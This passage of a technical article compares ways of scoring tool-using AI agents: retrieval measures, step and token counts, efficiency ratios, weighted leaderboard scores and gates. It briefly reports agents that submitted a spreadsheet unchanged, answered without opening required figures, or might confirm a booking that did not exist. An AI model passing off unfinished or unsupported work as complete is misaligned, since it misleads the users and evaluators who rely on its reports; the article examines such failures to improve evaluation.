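| GPT-5, Mixedbread search, submitted by Mixedbread | 74.1 | 80.3 | 21.2 |

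The last two entries use the same model and search tool, yet the entry with much lower recall has higher accuracy. The submitters presumably used different harnesses, and they may not have counted retrieved documents in the same way. Accuracy also depends a little on which LLM judge compares the answers with the reference. Where the table gives a second accuracy figure, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it differs from the main one by up to 2.4 points.

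Some newer agents work directly on the corpus instead of relying on a ranked list, so an evaluator may have no list to score along the way. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) compares several of these agents with conventional search agents on BrowseComp-Plus by accuracy, cost and number of calls, and uses nDCG only on a separate collection of COVID-19 research.

### Static and agentic tests of the same retrievers

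BRIGHT-PRO tests more retrievers than the two GPT-5 used. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues scored 13 retrievers on single queries, then gave ten of them, one at a time, to a GPT-5-mini agent answering 175 questions. The agent made exactly three searches per question, each returning five passages, and an LLM judge rated the final answers from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the ten, with α-nDCG on a scale of 0 to 100.

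| Retriever | α-nDCG@25, one query | α-nDCG@15, three searches | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 63.0 | 4.31 |
| DIVER-4B-1020 | 63.7 | 51.6 | 4.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 51.8 | 4.10 |
| GTE-7B | 45.5 | 52.7 | 4.23 |
| BM25 | 40.3 | 51.5 | 4.12 |

The same retriever is best on every measure, but the others only roughly keep their static order. BM25 is the weakest of the ten on single queries, yet after three searches it is level with DIVER-4B-1020, which led it by more than 20 points on single queries. Zhao and colleagues attribute this, as with BrowseComp-Plus, to the agent's follow-up queries, which contain concrete keywords that BM25 can match.

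The figures for the ten retrievers don't show that a list score from the agent's own searches predicts its answers better than a static score does. The rank correlation with answer quality is 0.70 for the static score and 0.61 for the score after three searches. With only ten retrievers and quality ratings between 4.07 and 4.31, neither correlation is precise, and the difference between them isn't meaningful.

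The ranking of search tools also depends on the agent. When the agents could decide when to stop searching, Zhao and colleagues multiplied answer quality by $e^{-0.05(R-1)}$, where $R$ is the number of searches, so each extra search lowers the score by about 5%. DIVER-4B-1020 came second on this score with GPT-5-mini but seventh with Qwen3.5-122B. A developer choosing a search tool should therefore test it with the agent that will use it. A static test is cheaper and is good enough to rule out most weak candidates.

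### Whether a model needs a position discount

nDCG's discount assumes a reader who may stop early, but a language model receives the whole list at once, and in run A it picked the hotel in fourth place. The discount could still be right for another reason, if models make better use of what comes first.

Most of the evidence comes from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches and passes the results to a model to answer from. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) moved a single relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones for 500 questions. Qwen 7B did best when the passage was near the start or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. nDCG falls steadily as the passage moves down, so in the second half of the list it drops while the model's performance improves.

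This effect almost disappears with ordinary search results. For each question, Trappolini and colleagues drew ten random sets of five passages from the top 25 results and had a model answer from each set. A useful score should rank the sets that led to correct answers first, then those where the model declined to answer, then those that led to wrong answers. They tested six models on five question sets. In all 30 combinations, precision, which ignores position, had a higher rank correlation with this ideal order than nDCG did. The average correlation was 0.58 for precision and 0.54 for nDCG.

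*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) explains why a passage's position matters so little. Good search tools also return passages that look relevant but mislead the model. On more than 60% of queries, at least one of the top ten passages was highly distracting. A favourable position makes a model more likely to use a relevant passage, but also more likely to be misled by a distracting one, and the two effects roughly cancel. Arranging passages to suit a model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them.

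The content of the irrelevant passages matters more. Trappolini and colleagues gave models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the four were highly distracting than when they were weakly distracting. nDCG doesn't capture this difference, because it gives every irrelevant item a gain of zero. In the hotel search, an unsuitable hotel that advertises a "quiet garden" but stands beside a motorway would be more likely to mislead the agent than one that advertises its nightclub. This may be why Run D recommended the unsuitable hotel at the top of the list.

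Their own measure, UDCG, therefore subtracts something for distraction:

$$\text{UDCG}=\sigma\left(U^{+}-\gamma\,U^{-}\right)$$

To judge a passage, they give the model that passage alone and record the probability that it attempts an answer. $U^{+}$ is the sum of these probabilities for the relevant passages, divided by the number of passages in the whole list, and $U^{-}$ is the same for the irrelevant ones. The weight $\gamma$ is 1/3, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. UDCG's average correlation was 0.64. A version with a separately learned weight for each position also averaged 0.64, so the position weights added almost nothing.

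*CAR* (2026), by contrast, uses nDCG@5 as its main ranking measure, on the grounds that the top-ranked evidence matters most to the model that writes the answer. Its test reorders a larger pool of candidates and passes the top five to that model. Ranking therefore matters, because a passage in sixth place never reaches the model. This supports scoring only the top five, but it doesn't support giving first place more weight than fifth, as nDCG does.

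A smooth discount might suit an agent that sees only short previews and decides which documents to open, since it could behave more like a person looking at a page of search results. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening full documents, it opened about two per question and its accuracy rose from 35% to 44%. They didn't report whether it favoured documents near the top of the results.

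When the model receives a short list in full, precision and recall at the number of items shown are better choices than nDCG. The evidence is strongest for questions with one short answer and a single search. The six models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and newer models may be harder to distract. UDCG requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

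### How well recall predicts the answer

Studies of recall and answer quality seem to contradict each other. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) kept the answering model fixed and changed only the retriever. Across groups of questions, average answer F1 rose almost linearly with average recall, with a correlation of 0.97 for the top five results. When the retriever missed the relevant passage, F1 fell to between 12 and 14, below the 17 to 19 the model scored on the same questions with no passages.

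*Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found that recall@5 explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one article. But it compared individual questions, not group averages, and whether a model answers a particular question correctly also depends on how hard the question is, what the model learned in training and how the reference answer is worded. Much of this variation evens out in an average over many questions, so recall can be a good way to compare two search tools even if it predicts individual answers poorly.

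Part of the gap on single questions arises because many systems trim the retrieved text to fit a limit before the model reads it. This trimming removed the answer in 27% of the questions for which retrieval was perfect. Adding a simple check of whether the answer was still in the text raised the explained variation from 8.5% to 25.7%. An evaluator should therefore calculate recall from the text the model received, not from what the search tool returned.

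"Recall" can also mean the share of the documents mathematically nearest to the query that a fast, approximate search finds. *ANN Search* (2026) lowered this kind of recall from 1.0 to 0.4 and found that answer quality barely changed. Missing some of the nearest documents does little harm if the documents in their place are nearly as close to the query. The result doesn't show that an agent can do without 60% of the relevant documents.

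Retrieval scores based on facts instead of documents seem to predict the quality of answers well. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports a correlation of almost 0.7 between people's ratings of answers and *claim recall*, the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports. According to the paper, the relevance of the documents alone probably can't explain so high a figure. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) also reports that retrieval scores based on facts reliably predict the quality of the output, especially when the search and the final answer have the same goal. It adds that the link can weaken in systems that search repeatedly, as most agents do.

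## Counting steps as a measure of efficiency

Each extra search takes time and usually costs money, even when it improves the answer. Benchmarks mostly measure this by counting, and what they count can change which agent looks more efficient.

### What to count

The receipt audit from the first section is a good example. It comes from TAE-Bench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026. All four models succeeded, with these counts:

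| Model | Calls | Rounds | Calls per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 | 1.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol made the fewest calls and GPT-6.1 Terra needed the fewest rounds, so the two counts rank them in opposite order. Terra's approach would cost more than Sol's if the text-recognition service charged per image, but it would probably be faster if most of the delay came from waiting for the model to write. DeepSeek sent its text-recognition calls four at a time, over eight rounds. Sending them in two batches of 16 would have cut its total from 58 rounds to 52 with the same number of calls.

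Some scorers count a batch of parallel calls as one step. This is nearly the same as counting rounds, except that it leaves out rounds without any calls.

A single call can also do the work of several. In the *CORE* harness, one search call can include several queries. On one TAE-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra encoded a problem, solved it and saved the result in one Python call, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro used eight calls for the same work. Call counts are therefore comparable only between agents with the same tools, and even then a model that writes programs will tend to have a lower count.

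The number of user turns measures how often a person has to reply, which a total step count doesn't show. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks in which the shopper reveals some requirements only when asked. Asking the shopper a question is a tool call in this benchmark, so it adds as much to the count as looking up a product. GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models asked in only 10 to 20% of tasks. If people's time matters, evaluators should count questions to the user separately.

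### Which runs to average

Let $c_i$ be the number of steps in run $i$ and $R$ the set of runs included. The mean number of steps is

$$\bar c=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}c_i$$

Runs A, B and D of the hotel search took one step each and run C took three. The mean is 1.5 over all four runs and 1.67 over the three that succeeded. Including run D makes the agent look more efficient because D failed quickly. An agent that gave up after one call on every task would score even better, with a mean of 1. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of steps as one of six measures of agent behaviour and warns that a low number can mean the agent stopped too early.

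In longer tasks, failures usually raise the average number of steps. All 27 models on TAE-Bench averaged more calls and more rounds in failed runs than in successful ones, and the median model used about twice as many rounds when it failed. Kimi-K3 failed 31% of the tasks and spent 77% of its tokens on them. A budget should use the mean over all runs, because failed runs cost money too.

A mean over successes shows how much work a good result took, but it depends on which tasks the model can solve. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, trained the same small model on two versions of their data. Both trained models solved about 31% of the benchmark's 145 tasks on a single attempt. Given four attempts, the model trained on the fuller data solved 47% of the tasks at least once, against 40% for the other. But on a measure that combines correct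 calls with efficiency and covers only solved tasks, it scored 0.35 against the other's 0.41. Kim and colleagues explain that the additional tasks it solved were longer, and that even correct runs on longer tasks score lower for efficiency.

Dividing all the steps, including those in failed runs, by the number of successes avoids both problems. The hotel agent made six calls for three successes, or two calls per success. On TAE-Bench's harder tasks, GPT-6 Astra made about 40 calls per solved task and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about 54. Astra made more calls per run (26.2, against 22.6 for Sonnet), but it solved 65% of the tasks, while Sonnet solved 42%.

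The mean can also hide the shape of the distribution. In Du and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 had a mean of 33.9 calls and a median of 16, while GPT-5.4 had a mean of 25.1 and a median of 20. Opus made fewer calls than GPT-5.4 in a typical run but more on average. About 15% of Opus's runs never reached a recommendation. If those runs each used about 100 calls, the limit, its other runs averaged about 22.

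### Measures against a reference path

Twenty calls may be wasteful for some tasks but not others, so many measures compare the number of steps an agent takes, $c_i$, with the number in a reference path, $c_i^*$. The simplest measure is the number of extra steps, $c_i-c_i^*$. The ratio $c_i/c_i^*$ instead gives extra steps more weight on shorter tasks. Two extra calls double the length of a two-call task but add only 10% to a twenty-call task.

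Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, use the ratio, although they call it the "minimality gap". Their benchmark has 102 research episodes, in which an agent finds scientific papers and combines evidence from their figures and tables. A checklist gives the minimal set of calls for each episode. With $s_i$ equal to 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, the measure is

$$\text{MG}=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,c_i/c_i^*}{\sum_i s_i}$$

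A value of 1 means no excess. GPT-5.2 scored 1.30, Grok-4.1 scored 3.07, and two human experts scored 1.01. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B also scored 1.01, but it completed only 14% of the episodes, compared with 40% for GPT-5.2 and 85% for the experts. On the questions it answered correctly, it had opened only 49% of the required figures and tables, compared with 87% for the experts. Its score was therefore probably low partly because it answered some questions without opening the required figures and tables.

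Kim and colleagues set a maximum number of calls for each task and give an efficiency of zero to any run that exceeds it. Within the maximum, with $d_i$ the number of duplicate calls, efficiency is

$$\text{Eff}_i=\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1-\frac{d_i}{c_i}\right)+\frac{c_i^*}{c_i}\right]$$

None of run C's calls is an exact duplicate, so its efficiency is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67. If the maximum were two calls, its efficiency would be 0. The first term stays at 1 as long as no call is repeated, so an agent can make many different useless calls and still score at least 0.5, but going even one call over the maximum reduces the score to 0. For example, if the reference path has three calls and the maximum is five, a run with five different calls scores 0.80 and a run with six scores 0.

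*Success weighted by path length* puts success and length into one number:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\frac{c_i^*}{\max(c_i,\,c_i^*)}$$

Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed this measure in 2018, in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, for simulated robots that have to navigate to a goal. In their version, $c_i$ is the distance the robot travels and $c_i^*$ is the shortest distance from start to goal. The maximum in the denominator stops a run from scoring above 1.

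The table applies these measures to the hotel runs, with one call as the reference path.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Extra steps | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ratio, successes only | 1 | 1 | 3 | left out |
| Efficiency within a maximum of 3, successes only | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | left out |
| Success weighted by path length | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Only the last measure penalises run D for recommending the wrong hotel. The mean of this measure over the four runs is 0.58. An agent that succeeded on 58% of tasks with no wasted steps would get the same score, and so would one that always succeeded but took 1.7 times as many steps as necessary. The success rate therefore has to appear beside the mean score.

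### Better routes and useful checks

In navigation, a program can calculate the shortest route from a map. Tool tasks rarely have an equivalent, so $c_i^*$ is usually the number of calls in the shortest solution the annotators thought of. If they recorded five calls when three are enough, a run with five calls gets full marks. A run with three calls gets a ratio of 0.6, which should be impossible, and Kim and colleagues' efficiency rises above 1.

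Agents can find routes that the annotators missed. In one TAE-Bench task, the agent had to recover a hidden rule. The reference solution kept three intermediate products and searched for two unknown columns together. GPT-6 Astra kept a fourth product, so it had to search for only one. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their reference solutions as feasible rather than optimal.

Comparing a run with a reference path also makes every check look like waste. Run C's third search found no better hotel, but sorting by noise gave the agent some evidence that its choice was quiet. A user who sleeps badly might think that worth one more search.

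Checks matter more when the agent produces a file or changes a record. In another TAE-Bench task, Qwen3.8-Max printed the only formula cell that was still empty in a spreadsheet, then submitted the file unchanged. Qwen4-Max started with a worse draft, but it found the gaps, fixed them and checked every period again. A score based only on the number of steps would reward skipping the repair and the final check.

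One remedy is to penalise extra calls according to the harm they can do. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde forgive many extra lookups by their shopping agents but penalise even the first unjustified change to the cart. They count a repeated call as redundant only if nothing has changed since the agent last made it, so reading the cart again after adding a product is a legitimate check.

### TAE-Bench and the effective interaction rate

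TAE-Bench replaces the reference path with a graph of the evidence an agent may need. It has 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In the 148 *routine* tasks, the agent follows stated rules, for example by applying an expense policy to receipts. In the 43 *strategy* tasks, it also has to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours recorded in a spreadsheet.

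Three experts independently solved every task, producing 573 solutions. The annotators pooled the facts, intermediate results and final states from these solutions into one graph per task, with 11,846 nodes in total. Each node has a program that checks whether a call has established it. In the graph for one receipt audit, the node that classifies claim C04 as alcohol depends on one node for the receipt and another for the rule about alcohol. An agent can establish the receipt node by running text recognition or by viewing the image, so the graph doesn't prescribe a tool or an order.

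Every call then gets one of four labels:

- *Effective*: the call establishes a new node, or it prepares something that such a call later uses, for example by writing a script.
- *Error*: the call fails.
- *Repeat*: the call is identical to an earlier successful one.
- *Redundant*: the call works but contributes nothing new.

If $U_i$ of the $c_i$ calls in run $i$ are effective and $S$ is the set of successful runs, the *effective interaction rate* is

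$$\text{EIR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{U_i}{c_i}$$

Suppose the graph for the hotel search has one node for each of the three relevant hotels. Runs A and B then have a rate of 1, since the graph accepts any call that finds the hotels. Run C has a rate of 1/3 because only one of its three calls was effective, while one was an error and one was redundant. Run D is left out because it failed, so the agent's rate over the other three runs is 0.78.

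All 27 models had lower accuracy and a lower effective rate on strategy tasks than on routine ones. The table shows the strategy-task results for six of them. Call and token counts are means over all runs.

| Model | Solved, of 43 | Effective rate | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 52.4% | 26.2 | 0.93 million |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 28 | 33.9% | 62.4 | 4.85 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 | 50.2% | 24.8 | 0.79 million |
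| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 60.6% | 23.9 | 0.81 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 54.6% | 22.6 | 1.30 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18 | 22.3% | 92.7 | 12.58 million |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved the same number of tasks, but Kimi made more than twice as many calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also tied, but their call counts differed by a factor of four.

The labels also show which kinds of calls a more efficient model avoids. On tasks that both models solved, MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls than the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Redundant calls accounted for 82% of the difference, and errors and exact repeats for only 8%. A scorer that counted only failed or duplicated calls would therefore have missed most of it.

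The effective rate still undervalues checks, because confirming a fact with a second tool earns no credit once the first call has established the node. The rule for repeats also doesn't account for changes between calls, so reopening a file after editing it counts as a repeat if the arguments are the same. A graph built from a few solutions can also leave out useful exploration. The paper describes how two reviewers should check the labels and allows a rule to miss up to 10% of the useful calls, but it reports no results from such a check. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one wastes more calls.

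### Comparing models on the same tasks

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 strategy tasks, but not necessarily the same 28. If one solved longer tasks, its higher count could be due to the tasks rather than the model. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare pairs of models on the tasks that both solved. The last column below is the first model's effective rate minus the second's, in percentage points.

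| Pair | Tasks both solved | Mean calls | Difference in effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra | 158 | 15.2, 18.9 | +8.2 |
| Gemini-4-Argon, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 105 | 16.4, 36.0 | +28.9 |
| Qwen4-Max, Qwen3.8-Max | 127 | 26.6, 26.8 | +4.0 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, Kimi-K3 | 127 | 27.0, 29.7 | −2.6 |

Astra's advantage over Terra is fairly certain, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 4.8 fewer calls. The two Qwen models made almost the same number of calls, although the newer one had a higher effective rate.

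In the Kimi pair, the newer model made fewer calls but had a slightly lower effective rate. This can happen without more useless calls, because each call counts once no matter how many facts it establishes. Suppose a run has eight effective calls and four useless ones, for a rate of 0.67. If the agent combines the eight into two larger calls and still makes the four useless ones, it makes half as many calls and its rate falls to 0.33. Reports should therefore always give the number of calls alongside the effective rate.

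Comparing models only on tasks they all solved leaves out hard tasks. Only 18 of the 191 tasks were solved by all 27 models. One comparison of six models kept 93 tasks, but only six were strategy tasks. The results therefore mostly describe routine work. Each pair of models also has its own set of shared tasks, so the differences between pairs can't be combined into one ranking.

### Limits on the number of steps

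Most benchmarks stop an agent after a maximum number of steps, partly to control costs. The limit affects accuracy as well as the step count. Du and colleagues allow 100 calls per task. Only 225 of their 4,634 runs reached that limit, and judging from the completion rates, roughly 180 of these came from Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, two models that search a lot.

Cutting the recorded runs off after 50 calls, to test a lower limit, reduced accuracy by 3.6 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.0 points for Kimi K2.6. The ranking of the seven models stayed the same because Opus led by ten points, and Kimi was already just behind GPT-5.4 and seven points ahead of the next model. With closer scores, the same limit could have changed the order. Calls 76 to 100 mattered less, adding 0.6 points on average and at most 1.5 for any model.

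Cutting off a recorded run could overstate the loss from a step limit, because an agent that knows it has only 50 calls may search less and answer sooner. Dong and colleagues instead reran their agents with different limits. Success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 steps per question, but hardly at all from 10 to 15. By then few runs were hitting the limit, and the remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading a figure.

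A step limit also distorts the average step count. If the limit is 100 calls, a run that would have needed 160 is counted as 100, so the mean understates how many calls the agent would have needed. Anyone publishing a mean should also give the limit and the share of runs that reached it.

A fixed turn limit gives small tasks more slack than large ones. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde instead allow three user turns plus a number that grows with the shopping list. A customer who wants one product and knows what it is gets four turns, while a customer who wants eight and changes direction partway through gets 21. This is fairer across tasks, although the designers still choose the multipliers that set the limit.

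### Steps, tokens, money and time

Step counts are often used as a proxy for resource use. On TAE-Bench, Liu and colleagues predicted the number of tokens each model used on a task from the number of rounds and, separately, from the number of calls. Rounds were the better predictor for all 27 models. For the median model, rounds explained 94% of the variation in token use on tasks held out from the fit, while calls explained 79%.

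The reason is that every round resends the whole conversation. If the first input has $b$ tokens and each round adds $k$, then $J$ rounds take in

$$Jb+\frac{k\,J(J-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With $b=5{,}000$ and $k=1{,}000$, ten rounds take in 95,000 tokens and twenty take in 290,000, about three times as many. The fitted curves for TAE-Bench are about as steep, since doubling the rounds multiplied tokens by roughly 3.2 for the median model.

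Batching avoids much of this. Suppose an agent makes 12 lookups, each returning 1,000 tokens, and then answers. Making one lookup per round takes 13 rounds and 143,000 input tokens. Sending all 12 together takes two rounds and 22,000 input tokens, although the number of calls is the same. Batching isn't possible when one lookup depends on the result of another, which may be why successful runs on strategy tasks mostly had about one call per round.

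On the 158 tasks that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra solved, Astra made fewer calls but used about 65,000 more tokens per task. Terra grouped its calls into fewer rounds. Astra used 69,000 more *cache reads* per task, but slightly fewer tokens of other types. Cache reads are tokens from earlier in the conversation that the provider has already processed and usually bills at a lower rate. If they cost a tenth of the normal price, Astra's extra cache reads cost as much as about 7,000 new tokens. A token total that mixes the types can therefore mislead almost as much as a call count. Providers also record tokens differently, which makes small differences between companies' models hard to interpret.

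The number of rounds predicts token use well only while the harness stays the same, so comparing rounds across harnesses can favour the one that uses more tokens. In Liu and colleagues' tests of RS-Claw, loading tool descriptions on request instead of all at once raised GPT-5's rounds per question from about 6 to about 14, because looking up tools takes extra rounds. But each round was much shorter, so total input fell from 134,000 to 107,000 tokens, and accuracy rose by three points.

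Steps are a good substitute for cost when a developer compares two versions of a prompt with the same model, harness and tools, and when the calls return similar amounts of text. They are also the right measure when each call carries a fee or uses up a quota. For most other comparisons of cost, the evaluator should report tokens, divided into new input, cached input and output. Money is better still when the models have different prices:

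$$\text{cost}=p_{\text{in}}T_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{cache}}T_{\text{cache}}+p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}+\text{tool fees}$$

Here each $T$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is the price of one token of that type. Prices change, so a report should give the token counts and the date of the prices along with the total cost.

Measuring delay requires timing the run. The number of rounds is a fair guide to waiting time when calls run one after another and take about equally long. But a single shell command on TAE-Bench may run for up to ten minutes, and it counts as one step, the same as a calculator sum. Calls that a model sends together don't always run at the same time, so even the number of rounds can understate the wait.

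Running agents on benchmarks can be expensive and slow. Guo and colleagues put the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 professional tasks, at about $10,900, or $23 per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash took about 2.7 days on the same benchmark even with ten tasks running at once, or more than an hour per task.

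## Reporting the scores together

A published table usually has one row per agent, and the evaluator must decide which scores to include and whether to combine them. Here are the four hotel runs with one score of each kind, with calls scored by the strict rule.

| Run | Strict call score | nDCG@5 of the last list | Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | suitable hotel | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.99 | suitable hotel | 1 |
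| C | 0 | 1.00 | suitable hotel | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0.51 | wrong hotel | 1 |

No run has the best value in every column, so any single ranking depends on how much each column counts.

### Weighted averages

The usual way to get one number is a weighted average. With weight $w$ on the call and the rest on the list, it is

$$\text{score}=w\cdot\text{call}+(1-w)\cdot\text{nDCG}$$

| Weight on the call | A | B | C | D |
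|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

With equal weights, A and D tie for first place, although D recommended the wrong hotel. With a weight of 0.2 for the call and 0.8 for the result, C and B lead. The order flips when the call has about a third of the weight, so the evaluator needs a reason to set its weight above or below that point. The best reasons come from outside the scores, such as how much a bad call and a bad list would each harm the company.

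No choice of $w$ separates A from D, because neither component depends on the answer. Adding the outcome as a third component with equal weight puts D last, but D still scores 0.50 for a recommendation that doesn't help the user.

An evaluator who publishes an average can at least check how much the ranking depends on the weights. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data science agents, averages scores for reasoning, code and the final result. It recomputes the ranking of 13 agents under all 66 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in 60 of them and MiMo-V2-Pro in the six that give the most weight to code, so the winner changes only for readers who care about little except code.

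### The Berkeley leaderboard's overall score

The current version of the Berkeley leaderboard, version 4, also ranks models by a weighted average. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a separate testing tool, gives the formula:

$$\text{overall}=0.4\,\text{agentic}+0.3\,\text{multi-turn}+0.1\,\text{live}+0.1\,\text{non-live}+0.1\,\text{hallucination}$$

The agentic score is the average of the web search and memory scores. The live and non-live categories contain single-turn calls, and the hallucination category tests whether the model refrains from calling a function when none fits.

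EvalScope reports a small trial of the model qwen-plus with category scores of 0.36, 0.375, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95, in the order of the formula. The overall score is 0.52, whereas a plain average would be 0.68. The weighting favours models that can sustain long tasks, since 70% of the score comes from agentic and multi-turn tasks. There is a good case for this weighting, because Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls, so the single-turn categories do little to distinguish them.

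The weighting has some less obvious effects too:

- A few questions count for a lot. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), which tests a system for training models, uses 3,890 Berkeley questions without web search. Only 131 of them test memory, but they carry a quarter of the score, so each counts nearly ten times as much as the average other question.
- The multi-turn score passes on its faults. On the 223 items that Liu and Han studied, GPT-5.4 ranked sixth of seven models by the official score. It ranked first when they scored whether a model acts when it has the information it needs and holds back when it doesn't.
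- A model that never calls a tool gets the full 10% for hallucination, because the test of willingness to call doesn't count towards the overall score. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), some models that struggle even with simple calls score almost perfectly in this category.

Incomplete runs are a further problem because their scores shouldn't be listed in the same column as full scores. Gorilla's software scores any category the evaluator didn't run as zero. Web search is easy to leave out because it requires an account with an outside search service, and without web search no model can score above 80%. *ImproveAnyTask* drops web search and divides the remaining weighted sum by 0.8. In EvalScope's trial, Gorilla's method would lower qwen-plus from 0.52 to 0.41, and *ImproveAnyTask*'s method would give 0.51.

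### Separate columns and gates

The simplest alternative is to report each score in its own column and let readers weigh them. This preserves all the scores, and readers can see at once that A and D made the same call but only A's answer was right. Separate columns don't produce an overall ranking, which is a drawback for someone who has to pick one agent, but that person usually knows better than the evaluator which score matters.

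A *gate* makes one score a condition for the others. If the outcome is the gate, D gets zero whatever its call score. The evaluator can then compare the successful runs, A, B and C, by steps, which puts A and B ahead of C without any weights. Averaging their call and list scores instead would again require choosing $w$.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports both a weighted average and a rule for accepting a piece of work. The rule applies to the separate components, so changing the weights affected the average but not the acceptance rates. Those rates were 15.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 12.9% for the Claude and Gemini agents.

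A gate gives a run zero even when the outcome check has failed it by mistake, and the experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit disagreed with almost a fifth of official verdicts. A gate also gives the same zero to an agent that never found the search tool and to one that went wrong only in its last sentence, so developers who want to repair an agent still need the separate columns for failed runs.

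Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, around gates. After each turn, a program checks facts about the test environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event. The turn passes only if every required check passes:

$$C_{\text{state}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\text{check } j \text{ passes}]$$

An LLM judge then grades only what these checks can't cover, such as how clearly the agent communicated or whether it followed a policy, and it can't overrule a failed check. If the Lisbon user had asked for a booking and the agent had confirmed a reservation that didn't exist, the response would have failed before the judge read it, however friendly it was. When a call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records success at the first attempt separately from success after a repair.

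Six models each attempted 70 tasks, and the benchmark's verdict agreed with the experts' in 401 of 420 cases, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts accepted. The state checks passed 348 runs and the judge then rejected only two of them, so the result supports the state checks but shows little about how well the judge works.

An evaluator whose only mistake is failing tasks that should pass can still distort a comparison if it does this more often for some models than for others. The benchmark passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 tasks and GPT-4o-mini on 58. The experts also passed Sonnet on 66 but passed GPT-4o-mini on 64, which reduces Sonnet's lead from eight tasks to two.

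The 95.5% is higher than the agreement the audit found for any of the four existing benchmarks, but Vaghasiya and colleagues measured it on different tasks and mostly with different models. They present it as support for the design, not as a controlled comparison. A direct test would apply this kind of state check to the Berkeley and τ²-bench runs that the experts had already reviewed.

### Plotting success against cost

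Tool calls and dollars are hard to average with success, because there is no obvious exchange rate between either of them and a percentage point of success. A plot with success on one axis and calls or dollars on the other doesn't need an exchange rate. An agent is on the *Pareto frontier* of such a plot if no other agent is better on one axis and at least as good on the other. *E-Bench* plots average success against the model's dollar cost per task and draws the frontier as a dashed line.

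Which agents are on the frontier depends partly on how resource use is measured. Of the six models whose results on TAE-Bench's strategy tasks appear in the previous section, only GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra are on the frontier when resource use is measured in tokens. Measuring it in tool calls adds GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because both made fewer calls than Terra.

*E-Bench* also shows why a fixed penalty per call would be a mistake. Across 33 combinations of model and product, agents that made more calls tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.57), so the penalty would tend to lower the scores of the better agents. A low count often meant that the agent had acted before it had the information it needed. When the agents could also write programs, the correlation became negative (−0.36), since one program can do the work of many calls, and the same penalty would tend to favor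 the better agents.

### Repeated runs

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in 12 configurations. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Scores varied even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was set to zero. In one such configuration, Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. An improvement of two or three points measured with one run per task may therefore be luck.

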